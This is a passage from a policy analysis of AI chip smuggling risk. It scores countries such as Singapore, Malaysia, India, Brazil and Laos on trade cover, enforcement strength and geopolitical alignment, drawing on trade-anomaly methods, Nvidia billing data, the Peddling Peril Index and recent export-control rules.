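Value per kilogram can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. At $33,000 a chip, an eight-chip server is worth about $264,000, or more than $2,000 a kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $400 a kilogram. This test works only if shippers declare the value honestly.

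The next step is to compare trade with a baseline from before the controls, using October 2022 as the dividing line. BIS uses the same date for individual buyers, and treats a sharp rise in a customer's purchases of AI chips after that month as a warning sign. But legitimate demand also rose sharply after ChatGPT came out less than two months later. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, so a country whose imports of AI servers rose sevenfold over that period would have grown more slowly than the market.

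The analyst therefore also needs to compare the country with other countries, and servers with other goods. Suppose these are exports to China:

| Exporter and goods | Before controls | After controls | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country E, servers | $100 million | $900 million | 9 times |
| Country E, other electronics | $2 billion | $3 billion | 1.5 times |
| Other countries, servers | $5 billion | $15 billion | 3 times |
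| Other countries, other electronics | $100 billion | $100 billion | None |

Server exports tripled elsewhere, and E's overall electronics exports grew by half. If E's server exports had grown in line with both trends, they would have risen 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times, to $450 million. E exported twice that. If the $450 million excess consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 13,600 AI chips. Economists call this comparison a triple difference and usually calculate it with logarithms: (ln 9 − ln 1.5) − (ln 3 − ln 1) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

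An analyst can also compare the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade. If Taiwan records $1 billion of server exports to E, then E should record about $1 billion of server imports from Taiwan. E's figure will normally be slightly higher because import values include freight and insurance. A steady mismatch is no cause for alarm, but if E's figure fell suddenly from 103% to 60% of Taiwan's, about $430 million of goods would be missing from E's records. Annual figures are better than monthly ones for this comparison because goods that leave in one month often arrive in the next.

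The same comparison is less reliable for trade between E and China. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, so China may record a server made in Taiwan as an import from Taiwan even if it came through E.

An anomaly may have an innocent cause. E may have opened a factory that assembles servers, or the newest models may simply cost more. Chinese companies could also lawfully buy weaker Nvidia chips for much of this period, and these fall under the same codes as the restricted ones. The analyst can settle some of these questions with factory records and invoices. A placebo test can help with the rest. The analyst repeats the calculation for a country or product where nobody expects diversion, and if the anomaly appears there too, smuggling is probably not the cause.

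### European goods lost on the way to Armenia

The best-documented use of these methods concerns Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the UK barred many exports to Russia. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) tested whether the barred goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods move between them and Russia with few checks. Trucks from Europe can also reach these countries by driving through Russia.

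The study covers monthly trade from January 2017 to December 2023, with 2,182 product codes marked as wholly or partly sanctioned. It uses a triple difference like the one above. After the sanctions, European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. There had been no clear difference in trend before the war. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia grew to more than three times the level expected from the trend in other goods. The new routes took only two to four months to set up.

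Import and export records also stopped matching. From 2017 to 2021, the three countries recorded about as much in imports from Europe as European customs recorded in exports to them. In 2022, the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points. In both 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods in the European export records did not appear in the three countries' import records. For one group of vehicle parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and Kyrgyzstan fell from 89% to 110% of Europe's recorded exports in earlier years to 30% in 2022.

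Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50% to 60% of the suspicious trade never arrived, presumably because the goods stayed in Russia.

Bad record-keeping is an unlikely explanation. In other neutral countries bordering the customs union, the ratio fell only about a tenth as much. A placebo test on European trade with India found no significant rise in missing goods. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods declined relative to other goods, as one would expect if smugglers had been using the route.

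The suspicious trade was modest in total. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries from the EU, the UK and the United States rose by about $5 billion, which offset less than 10% of the fall in direct European exports to Russia. But the share varied a lot by product, and for portable computers the rise in exports to the three countries was larger than the fall in those to Russia.

Detecting a route also doesn't close it. A later report, described by IntelliNews, found that shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

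The method would work less well for AI chips, because shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia do not cross China the way shipments from Germany to Kazakhstan can cross Russia. A smuggled server would usually enter Malaysia openly and leave later, so Malaysia's import records would match the exporter's records and only the reexport might look unusual. The anomaly in the Russian case was also very large, with additional trade from advanced economies equivalent to 8% to 11% of annual GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022.

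Malaysia's legitimate trade is large enough to hide large diversions. Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to Malaysia in early 2025 ran at about $19 billion a year. If ordinary errors made the two countries' records differ by 3%, the difference would be about $580 million, the price of more than 17,000 chips. In Laos, an unexplained $33 million of servers, or 1,000 chips, would be much easier to spot. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful in countries with little legitimate trade.

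### False labels and free zones

Smugglers can lie on their paperwork about the goods or the buyer, but only lies about the goods distort trade statistics. If they declare AI servers as "adapters", the servers are missing from the totals for the relevant codes. If they describe the servers correctly but invent a buyer, the totals stay accurate and analysts can't use them to detect the fraud.

*5G CATS* (2026) describes an alleged case of the second kind. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers with A100s, H100s and high-end gaming chips went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. An investigator could get a buyer's name to check only from records of individual shipments, like those in which C4ADS found its fifty.

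Chupilkin and colleagues looked for false labels, such as an industrial X-ray machine declared as a dental one, by examining product codes close to the sanctioned ones. They found no sign that mislabeling played an important part overall. This is only mildly reassuring about AI chips, because $13 million of servers could fit in a few truckloads and go unnoticed under a code that covers billions of dollars' worth of computer parts.

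Free zones create gaps in trade data even when everyone reports honestly. These are areas, often next to a port or airport, where companies can store goods without paying import duty. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a free zone, and others only when they leave it for the domestic market. In the second group of countries, a server could be stored in a free zone and re-exported without appearing in the import figures.

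Shipping documents may still help. BIS treats it as a warning sign if the final recipient of a large order is a freight forwarder, which would have little use for AI chips.

### Nvidia's Singapore billings

Company accounts can mislead in a similar way, because a sale may have one address for the bill and another for the goods. Nvidia's annual report for its 2025 fiscal year sorts revenue by billing address:

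| Fiscal year ending in January | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $23.7 billion | 18% |

Nvidia's billings to Singapore rose tenfold in two years, starting just after the first controls, but sales billed to the United States also rose more than sevenfold, so the AI boom accounts for much of the increase. Nvidia says in a footnote that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of what Nvidia billed there was shipped elsewhere.

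The footnote doesn't specify where. According to a later quarterly report quoted by Wccftech, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in the quarter ending in July 2025, and more than 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there was for customers based in the United States. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so its Singapore billings were about $10.3 billion. Customers based elsewhere therefore accounted for at most about $100 million of the controlled-chip revenue, enough for some 3,000 chips.

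This makes Nvidia's explanation credible, but it does not rule out diversion after chips are sold to American customers. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are American server makers, and the defendants in the Singapore fraud case allegedly deceived suppliers including Dell and Supermicro.

Nvidia now sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, which restates earlier years to match. For fiscal 2025, customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for $4.4 billion, so at least $19 billion of the Singapore billings must have been for companies headquartered in one of those three places.

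The restated figures show that Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to addresses in China in fiscal 2025 but sold $25 billion to companies headquartered there, so Chinese companies must have had at least $7.9 billion billed elsewhere. Much of this may have been lawful, since the figures include gaming cards and the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to China. The gap is therefore a reason to ask for more detail, not evidence of smuggling. The new tables don't list Singapore separately, so outsiders can no longer track billings there.

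### Scoring the five countries

A country's score for cover is the sum of three parts:

- 2 points if a $13 million shipment, the price of about 400 chips, would be less than 1% of its monthly electronics exports to China and Hong Kong
- 1 point if it has one of the world's 50 busiest container ports
- 1 point if it has one of the world's 20 busiest cargo airports

The anomaly score depends on how much trade remains unexplained over a year. The thresholds of $33 million and $330 million correspond to 1,000 and 10,000 chips.

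| Score | Unexplained trade in codes that include AI chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, after a careful test with good data |
| 1 | Less than $33 million, or nobody has run the test |
| 2 | $33 million or more, with a plausible innocent explanation still unchecked |
| 3 | $33 million to $330 million, after checks on the innocent explanations |
| 4 | More than $330 million, after the same checks |

As with demand, the trade score is the higher of the two, and shipments that already count as direct evidence do not count again.

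| Country | Cover | Anomalies | Trade score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3–4 |
| Malaysia | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3–4 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Laos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0–2 |

The anomaly scores are all 1 because no one has published a triple-difference test of AI chip trade for any of the five countries. Nvidia's billings do not raise Singapore's score because they are not deliveries and have a well-supported innocent explanation.

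Singapore gets the maximum score for cover. Its score would drop to 3 if its airport fell out of the top twenty, even though the change in ranking would make little difference to a smuggler.

Malaysia scores below 4 only because it has no cargo airport of that size, though trucks from Johor can reach Singapore's. Malaysia is also the best place to start looking for anomalies. BIS could compare Taiwan's records of server exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's import records, then check whether Malaysia's server exports to China have grown faster than its other electronics exports.

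India's score is the most likely to be out of date. Its electronics industry has grown quickly since 2021, and if its exports to China now pass the threshold, its score should be 3. Brazil's single point is for the port of Santos, and it probably overstates how easily a shipment of servers could be hidden among other trade there.

By these measures, Laos has no trade large enough to hide diverted chips, but the measures were designed for ports and airports. If the railway to Kunming starts to carry large amounts of electronics, a score of 2 would be fairer.

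## Scoring enforcement strength

Busy trade hides smuggled chips only while nobody looks closely at the right shipment. Enforcement strength is the chance that somebody will, and that the smuggler will pay for it. It has five parts:

- a law that covers exports of AI chips and their transit through the country
- penalties large enough to deter smugglers
- officials who can detect an illegal shipment or a false buyer
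- a record of prosecuting the people responsible
- cooperation with end-use checks by foreign inspectors

The law and penalties on paper need separate scores from what officials do in practice, because a good law can be poorly enforced. Suppose Country F's law covers every AI chip shipment, but its officials detect only 5% of the illegal ones and win a conviction in half of those cases. A smuggler there has a 2.5% chance of conviction per shipment. Country G's law covers only half of the shipments, but its officials detect 20% of the illegal ones it covers and also win a conviction in half of those cases. The chance there is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, which is twice as high as in Country F.

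### What corruption rankings miss

Grunewald and Aird reasoned that a country with weak rule of law would probably put less effort into finding shell companies and enforcing export law. They used Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks 180 countries by how corrupt they seem, as a rough proxy. They did not think the link was strong. Singapore ranked 5th cleanest in 2022, yet export enforcement experts told them that a lot of smuggled goods pass through it.

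Low corruption makes it hard to bribe customs officers, but the officers may still lack a law that covers AI chips or the time to search more cargo. Grunewald and Aird cite an estimate that only about one in ten shipping containers is inspected. Smugglers can therefore often get past customs officers without bribing them.

### The Peddling Peril Index

The closest thing to a ready-made enforcement score is *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that works mainly on nuclear weapons. The index ranks 200 countries and territories by how well they control trade in goods useful for weapons. This fourth and latest edition combines 104 indicators in five groups, using data from 2022 and 2023.

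| Group | Maximum points | Examples of indicators | World average, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | Membership of weapons treaties and export-control groups | 58% |
| Legislation | 200 | Laws on exports, imports, transit and transshipment | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | Tracking of consignments, electronic export declarations | 54% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | Banks' checks on customers, public registers of company owners | 30% |
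| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | Enforcement of transit law, ability to investigate | 42% |

The maximum score is 1,300 points, and no country scored more than 1,083. The table below shows three of the groups and the corruption ranking for the five example countries and Thailand.

| Country | Corruption rank, 2022 | Overall PPI rank | Legislation (of 200) | Detection (of 200) | Enforcement (of 400) |
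|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5th | 5th | 192 | 166 | 348 |
| Malaysia | 61st | 40th | 198 | 145 | 305 |
| Brazil | 94th | 50th | 188 | 159 | 276 |
| India | 85th | 54th | 189 | 159 | 250 |
| Thailand | 101st | 55th | 180 | 153 | 233 |
| Laos | 126th | 162nd | 110 | 66 | 180 |

The two rankings put the countries in nearly the same order, but they are not independent. The Corruption Perceptions Index is one of the PPI's enforcement indicators, so a regulator who added the two would count corruption twice.

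The PPI's legislation score is a poor guide to diversion risk. China gets 197 of 200 for its laws but only 58 of 400 for enforcement. The indicators also mainly concern nuclear goods, so a country can score very well on legislation without having any rule on AI chips.

Some of the 400 enforcement points are easy to earn. Interpol membership is worth about 19, and 193 of the 200 countries and territories have it. Other indicators are indirect. Albright and colleagues wanted to know whether companies could report their own illegal exports to the government, but they found no systematic data, so they used procedures for confessing to unpaid tax instead. They relied mostly on public sources, including what governments tell the United Nations about themselves, because visiting 200 countries would have cost too much. They also drew on interviews covering more than 60 countries.

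Sanctioned goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan while the PPI team was collecting its data, so these countries offer a rough test of the index. All three scored well above the world average of 579 points. Kazakhstan scored 842, and its enforcement score was higher than Malaysia's.

The index may have accurately measured these countries' ability to enforce their own laws. But the sanctions were European and British, and a customs service has little reason to stop exports that are legal under its own country's law. AI chips raise the same problem because smugglers are usually breaking an American rule.

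### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia is the only one of the five example countries that this section credits with an export rule written for AI chips. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced it on 14 July 2025. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out three steps:

1. The exporter compares the product with a list of technical limits. Any chip of 4,800 TPP or more is covered, which includes the A100 (just) and the H100 (easily), as are some weaker chips and servers containing any of them.
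2. At least 30 days before the shipment, the exporter emails MITI a form naming the chips, the end user, the final destination and the carrier.
3. MITI assesses the form and tells the exporter whether the shipment needs a permit.

The rule covers exports, transit and transshipment. It also covers goods in free zones, which import figures can miss. MITI also gives exporters a list of warning signs, such as buyers that are shell companies and unusually large numbers of chips for one data centre.

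The legal basis is narrower than these steps suggest. MITI used a "catch-all" power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets it control goods that are not on its usual list. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter has to notify MITI only if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction. A smuggler supplying H100s to a Chinese internet company for a chatbot could therefore argue that no notice was due. The three steps in MITI's guideline do not mention this limit, and cautious exporters will probably send the form anyway, but they are not the main diversion risk.

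If MITI requires a permit, the application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin, and MITI's checklist mentions the US licence by name. Malaysia can then block a shipment for lacking US approval, without having to judge the Chinese buyer itself.

The best evidence of how the rule works would be the number of forms MITI has received, permits it has refused and exporters it has charged. The servers Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia after the rule took effect, which are now reportedly in Shanghai, are a first test. If they left through a Malaysian port, either nobody sent MITI a truthful form or MITI let the shipment go. MITI could find out which by searching its forms for the company's name.

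### When a fine is too small

A Malaysian exporter who breaks the rule on purpose faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, about $5 million at four ringgit to the dollar. Unintentional breaches carry half these maximum penalties.

Whether a $5 million fine deters a company depends on the size of the shipment. Suppose a company smuggles 400 chips, paying $33,000 for each and making a 20% profit, or $2.64 million. If the fine is the only penalty, the company breaks even on average when the chance of getting caught is 2.64 ÷ (2.64 + 5), or about 35%. Below that, smuggling is profitable on average. The table compares this with two harsher penalties.

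| Shipment | Fine of $5 million | The same fine, and the court takes the chips | Fine of three times the chips' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 chips | 35% | 13% | 6% |
| 4,000 chips | 84% | 16% | 6% |

A fixed fine deters less as the shipment grows, while a fine based on the value of the goods deters large and small smugglers equally. Neither works well against a shell company with no money, so prison sentences for the people behind it probably matter more.

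### Singapore, Thailand and India

Under Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act, a court can fine a first offender up to three times the value of the goods. The Act covers transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports. But its list of controlled goods follows international agreements, which do not include the American category for AI chips, and its catch-all power concerns weapons of mass destruction.

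Since Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, prosecutors in the server case have relied on fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. But fraud requires deception. A company that bought servers intending to use them, ran short of money a year later and sold them to a buyer in Shanghai might not have defrauded anyone.

Thailand's main export-control law dates from 2019 and concerns trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. India controls sensitive goods through a national list and can fine offenders up to five times the value of the goods. Both countries get at least 90% of the PPI's points for legislation but only about 60% for enforcement.

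India's reported sale of AI chips to Russia illustrates the gap between American and local law. India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so a shipment could break US rules without breaking India's. (Whether a government would want to stop such a shipment is a question of alignment.)

Older laws may still cover some AI servers. Baker McKenzie advises exporters in Malaysia to check the country's ordinary list of strategic items as well as the AI chip rule, because goods on that list need a permit whether or not they meet the rule's limits. Singapore and India also list high-performance computers, so a regulator should ask each government which server models it considers covered.

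### Checks by American officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can partly make up for weak local enforcement by inspecting buyers itself. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from about 1,000 in 2021. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of them. The average is still only about 25 checks per country for all kinds of controlled products combined.

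Nearly all of these checks came after delivery. BIS made 1,786 post-shipment checks and only 54 before granting a licence. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every advance check. By visiting a buyer before delivery, BIS can stop a shell company from getting the servers instead of finding out later that they have gone. The November 2026 rule gives BIS many more chances to visit first, because most buyers in the five listed countries now need a licence.

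Staffing will limit how many of those chances BIS can take. It had only six officers in the wider region in 2025, but reports "a major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. For these scores, the number of new officers in places like Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok matters more than the total.

An officer also needs the host government's permission to visit. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on its Unverified List, which adds paperwork and removes some exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the buyer to the Entity List, which is much more restrictive.

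The policy seems to have had some effect even in China. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after verifying them.

Penalising a buyer because its government delayed an inspection is less useful against smugglers than against genuine data-centre companies. A genuine company will press its government to let the inspectors in. A smuggler has plenty of time to empty a warehouse in 120 days, and can set up a new shell company if the old one is penalised.

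### Scoring the five countries

The table defines scores of 0, 2 and 4, with 1 and 3 for cases in between. A country whose enforcement record is unknown also scores 2.

| Part | 0 (strong) | 2 | 4 (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Every export and transit of AI chips needs a permit | A rule names AI chips but covers only some uses | No export-control law, or a very incomplete one |
| Penalties | Prison, and fines that rise with the value of the goods | Large fixed fines without prison | Small fines only |
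| Detection | 170 or more of the PPI's 200 points | 130 to 149 points | Under 110 points |
| Prosecution | Convictions for diverting AI chips | Some action against diversion of other goods | Officials ignore strong evidence |
| Cooperation | Prompt end-use checks and shared evidence | Checks go ahead, but slowly | The government blocks checks |

For the law, a general catch-all power that does not mention AI chips scores 3. For prosecution, charges without a conviction yet score 1.

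The prosecution score counts only diversion cases because total convictions and fines can mislead. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but these included people who smuggled guns to Mexico and one who filed false papers for stolen vehicles. In the same year, a single settlement with the software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of BIS's $108 million in civil penalties.

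The paper score is the worse of the scores for law and penalties, and the results score is the worst of the scores for detection, prosecution and cooperation. Taking the worst makes sense because each part depends on the others. For example, prosecutors cannot charge a smuggler nobody has detected.

A country's enforcement score is its results score, plus one point if its paper score is worse than its results score, up to a maximum of 4. Countries therefore get no credit for a good law until officials use it, and are penalized for a poor law even when their officials do well.

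| Country | Law | Penalties | Detection | Prosecution | Cooperation | Enforcement score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Malaysia | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| India | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Brazil | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Laos | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3–4 |

The prosecution and cooperation scores for every country except Singapore are placeholders, as are the penalty scores for Brazil and Laos. BIS could replace most of the cooperation scores using its own records of how long each government took to allow its last ten checks.

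Singapore gets a middling score despite ranking 5th in both indexes. Its police have charged people in a large AI chip case, and American officers make checks there, but its export law does not clearly cover the chips. Its score would improve to 1 if it required a permit for every export and transit of AI chips.

Malaysia has the same score because its rule is better but its public record of enforcing it is weaker. If MITI's figures showed that Malaysia had hardly ever used the rule, the score should be 3.

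India and Brazil would each improve to 2 by adopting a rule like Malaysia's. Brazil, whose law on sensitive exports dates from 1995, has had less reason to write one because no known case of AI chip diversion has passed through the country.

Laos scores 4 mainly because its officials are poorly placed to detect smuggling. Grunewald and Aird note that China has been building walls along its borders with Laos and other neighbours to stop smugglers, especially drug smugglers. This suggests that most of the policing happens on the Chinese side, where guards have no reason to turn back AI chips.

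## Scoring geopolitical alignment

Geopolitical alignment is a government's willingness to help enforce US export controls even when China would gain from a refusal. Suppose BIS learns that fifty AI servers will leave a country for Shenzhen tomorrow and asks the government to hold them. Local law lets officials do so but does not require it. A closely aligned government would be willing to hold the servers and share what it knows about the buyer.

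General friendship with Washington is weak evidence that a government is ready to enforce chip export controls. A government can buy American fighter jets and still be unwilling to stop a small shipment of servers if doing so would anger its largest trading partner. Trade concessions are even weaker evidence, because a promise to invest in American data centres gives customs officers no reason to inspect shipments. If either lowered a country's risk score, the score would partly measure what the country had offered the United States.

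### The proxies from 2022 and 2023

Grunewald and Aird expected governments more aligned with China to enforce export law less strictly when China benefits, and thought some might even help smugglers. They had no direct measure of this, so they used several proxies. The table adds Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to the five example countries.

| Country | Net view of China in a 2022 poll | Vote on debating the Uyghurs, 2022 | In the Belt and Road Initiative | Defence treaty with a Western country |
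|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0 | No vote | Yes | Yes, but not the United States |
| Malaysia | +5 | Abstained | Yes | Yes, but not the United States |
| India | −35 | Abstained | No | None listed |
| Brazil | +12 | Abstained | No | Yes, the United States |
| Laos | Not polled | No vote | Yes | None listed |
| Vietnam | −30 | No vote | Yes | None listed |
| UAE | +24 | Against | Yes | None listed |

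The poll figure is the percentage of people with a favourable view of China minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. The vote was in the UN Human Rights Council, on whether to debate China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Singapore, Laos and Vietnam were not on the Council that year. The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad.

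Grunewald and Aird also considered debt to China, which they put at 5% to 9% of GDP in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Debt gives Beijing leverage, though they noted that it can also cause resentment. Of the five example countries, debt matters most for Laos, whose government owes roughly half of its foreign debt to China.

The proxies conflict most for Vietnam. It fought a war with China in 1979 and disputes parts of the South China Sea with it. In a 2018 poll, 77% of Vietnamese respondents supported the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. But Vietnam is in the Belt and Road Initiative, and Chinese presidents and premiers have visited often. A regulator could rank Vietnam as hostile to China or close to it, depending on which proxy the regulator chose.

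None of these proxies shows how Vietnam would handle a shipment of smuggled servers. Public opinion may have little influence on customs policy in a one-party state, and joining an infrastructure programme does not commit a government to letting smugglers through. C4ADS found restricted chips going to China through Vietnam despite the public's dislike of China, but nobody has shown that the government knew.

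### UN votes and regional surveys

Votes in the UN General Assembly have two advantages over the Human Rights Council vote. Nearly every country takes part, and there are dozens of recorded votes a year. A simple measure uses only the votes on which the United States and China took opposite sides. If a country voted with China on 50 of 100 such votes, voted with the United States on 20 and abstained on 30, its score would be (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.3, on a scale from −1 (always with the United States) to +1 (always with China). Political scientists use a more refined measure, called an ideal point, which accounts for changes in the subjects put to a vote.

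India shows the main weakness of measuring alignment by General Assembly votes. It often votes against the United States on subjects such as the Middle East and disarmament, so the measure places it nearer to China than the two countries' border dispute would suggest. Votes about export controls would be more relevant, but there are too few to support a score by themselves. One example is the Chinese-sponsored resolution against undue restrictions on technology exports for peaceful purposes, which the General Assembly passed in December 2021 over US opposition.

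Each year, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys South-East Asian officials, academics, business people and others who follow regional affairs. It asks which side their country should choose if it had to align with either China or the United States. In 2024, 75% of Malaysian respondents chose China, as did 71% in Laos and 38% in Singapore. The Laotian figure had been 41% a year earlier. Laos's foreign policy had not changed that much, so the survey probably reflects the mood of a small sample as well as lasting views. A regulator should average several years, including the latest edition, and use another measure for India and Brazil, which the survey does not cover.

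### The UAE's promotion

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from its lists of countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4) and added it to Group A:5, which gives NATO members and other close partners easier access to sensitive goods. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral regimes through which countries coordinate export controls. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

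The promotion did not free every Emirati buyer from the AI chip controls. Countries in A:5 are normally exempt from the licence requirement that BIS applies to D:1 and D:4 countries, but BIS wrote a special provision to keep it for the UAE. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), then exempted particular buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for AI chips under the July 2026 rule |
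|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| G42, the country's leading AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed, but the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Eight American companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
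| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed unless BIS approves the company |

BIS raised the UAE's general status but continued to treat most of its companies as a possible diversion risk. For example, an unknown trading company in Dubai still needs a licence for a single H100 server.

Most of the reasons BIS gave have little to do with diversion. The notice cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its help during Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026), its trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. The reasons relevant to diversion are that the UAE has a working export-control system and that a BIS officer there works with the authorities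 against illicit buyers. The notice gives no diversion cases, number of end-use checks or record of intercepted shipments, though BIS may have considered such evidence without publishing it.

A government's support for Washington against Iran is poor evidence that it would also support Washington against China. Iran has fired missiles and drones at the UAE, which gives the Emirati government an obvious reason to help Washington. China has done nothing comparable, and it buys Gulf oil.

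Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) defends the change as closing a gap, because the old rules treated a security partner like a serious diversion risk. But a country can be both a security partner and a serious diversion risk, since a defence agreement does not reduce the traffic through Dubai's ports.

The evidence about China is mixed. US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee also describe close business ties between G42's chief executive and companies associated with the Chinese military. But in late 2023, G42 said it was cutting ties to Chinese suppliers, and a White House adviser later welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had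 pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Pressure seems to have worked on G42, though its change of suppliers does not show that the UAE government would stop a shipment. An analyst told Middle East Eye that the Emiratis had taken "a few steps back" from China without abandoning the relationship.

Critics thought the United States got too little in return for the promotion. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found no visible Emirati concessions on China. It also pointed out that the export licences had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and that these limits disappeared with the licences. The November 2026 rule probably restores part of this protection, because it controls large rentals to Chinese companies by end use, and the July approvals do not override end-use controls.

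Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had bought 49% of a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. Whether or not the purchase influenced BIS, outsiders cannot tell how much of the promotion reflects lower diversion risk, because the notice also cites defence, investment and gratitude.

### Leaving out Taiwan

Strategic ties can also keep a country off a list without any claim that its risk is low. In a 2025 proposal, Burga would apply his tighter limit on small orders to all D:1 and D:4 countries, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. He added these six because modelling suggested they might be diversion hotspots. He leaves out Taiwan as "a key strategic ally" and gives no other reason.

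Burga's list covers nine of Grunewald and Aird's ten likely smuggling routes, counting Vietnam through D:1 and Saudi Arabia and the UAE through D:4 as it then stood. It omits Taiwan, which had a major port, a major cargo airport, and as many Nvidia and AMD distributors as India.

Alliance status does not explain why Taiwan is off the list, since the Philippines and Thailand have defence treaties with the United States and are on it, while Taiwan has had no such treaty since 1980. A better argument for leaving Taiwan out is that its companies make most of the world's AI chips and many of the servers, so tighter limits could disrupt the supply chain. Its government also has an unusually strong reason to keep military technology from China, which threatens to invade. Taiwan put Huawei on its own export blacklist in 2025, and in July 2026 a Taiwanese court detained three people over alleged server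 smuggling.

These facts justify a very low alignment score, but Taiwan's ports are still busy and its distributors can still be deceived. BIS should score Taiwan on all five indicators, like anywhere else. If it then decides to exempt Taiwan for strategic reasons, it can record the exemption and the reason for it, so that inspectors still know to look there.

### Unwilling or unable

A regulator could reasonably want to drop this indicator because it overlaps with enforcement strength, which already includes cooperation with end-use checks. A government that dislikes American controls can show it by delaying the checks. Alignment is also the easiest of the five indicators to manipulate, because a president can change it by declaring a government a friend, while announcing a partnership doesn't reduce port traffic. The top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule looked much like a list of friendly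 governments.

Willingness and ability to enforce export controls should be scored separately so that BIS can tell which one a country lacks. Kazakhstan was able to stop sanctioned goods bound for Russia but was not willing to, so better scanners would not have helped. In a country that wants to help but has few trained officers, scanners and training would be worth funding.

Some overlap between enforcement and alignment is still likely, so each piece of evidence should count toward only one of them. End-use checks, prosecutions and the coverage of local law count toward enforcement. Alignment covers how a government responds to requests to hold shipments or share intelligence, and the policy it chooses when American and Chinese interests conflict.

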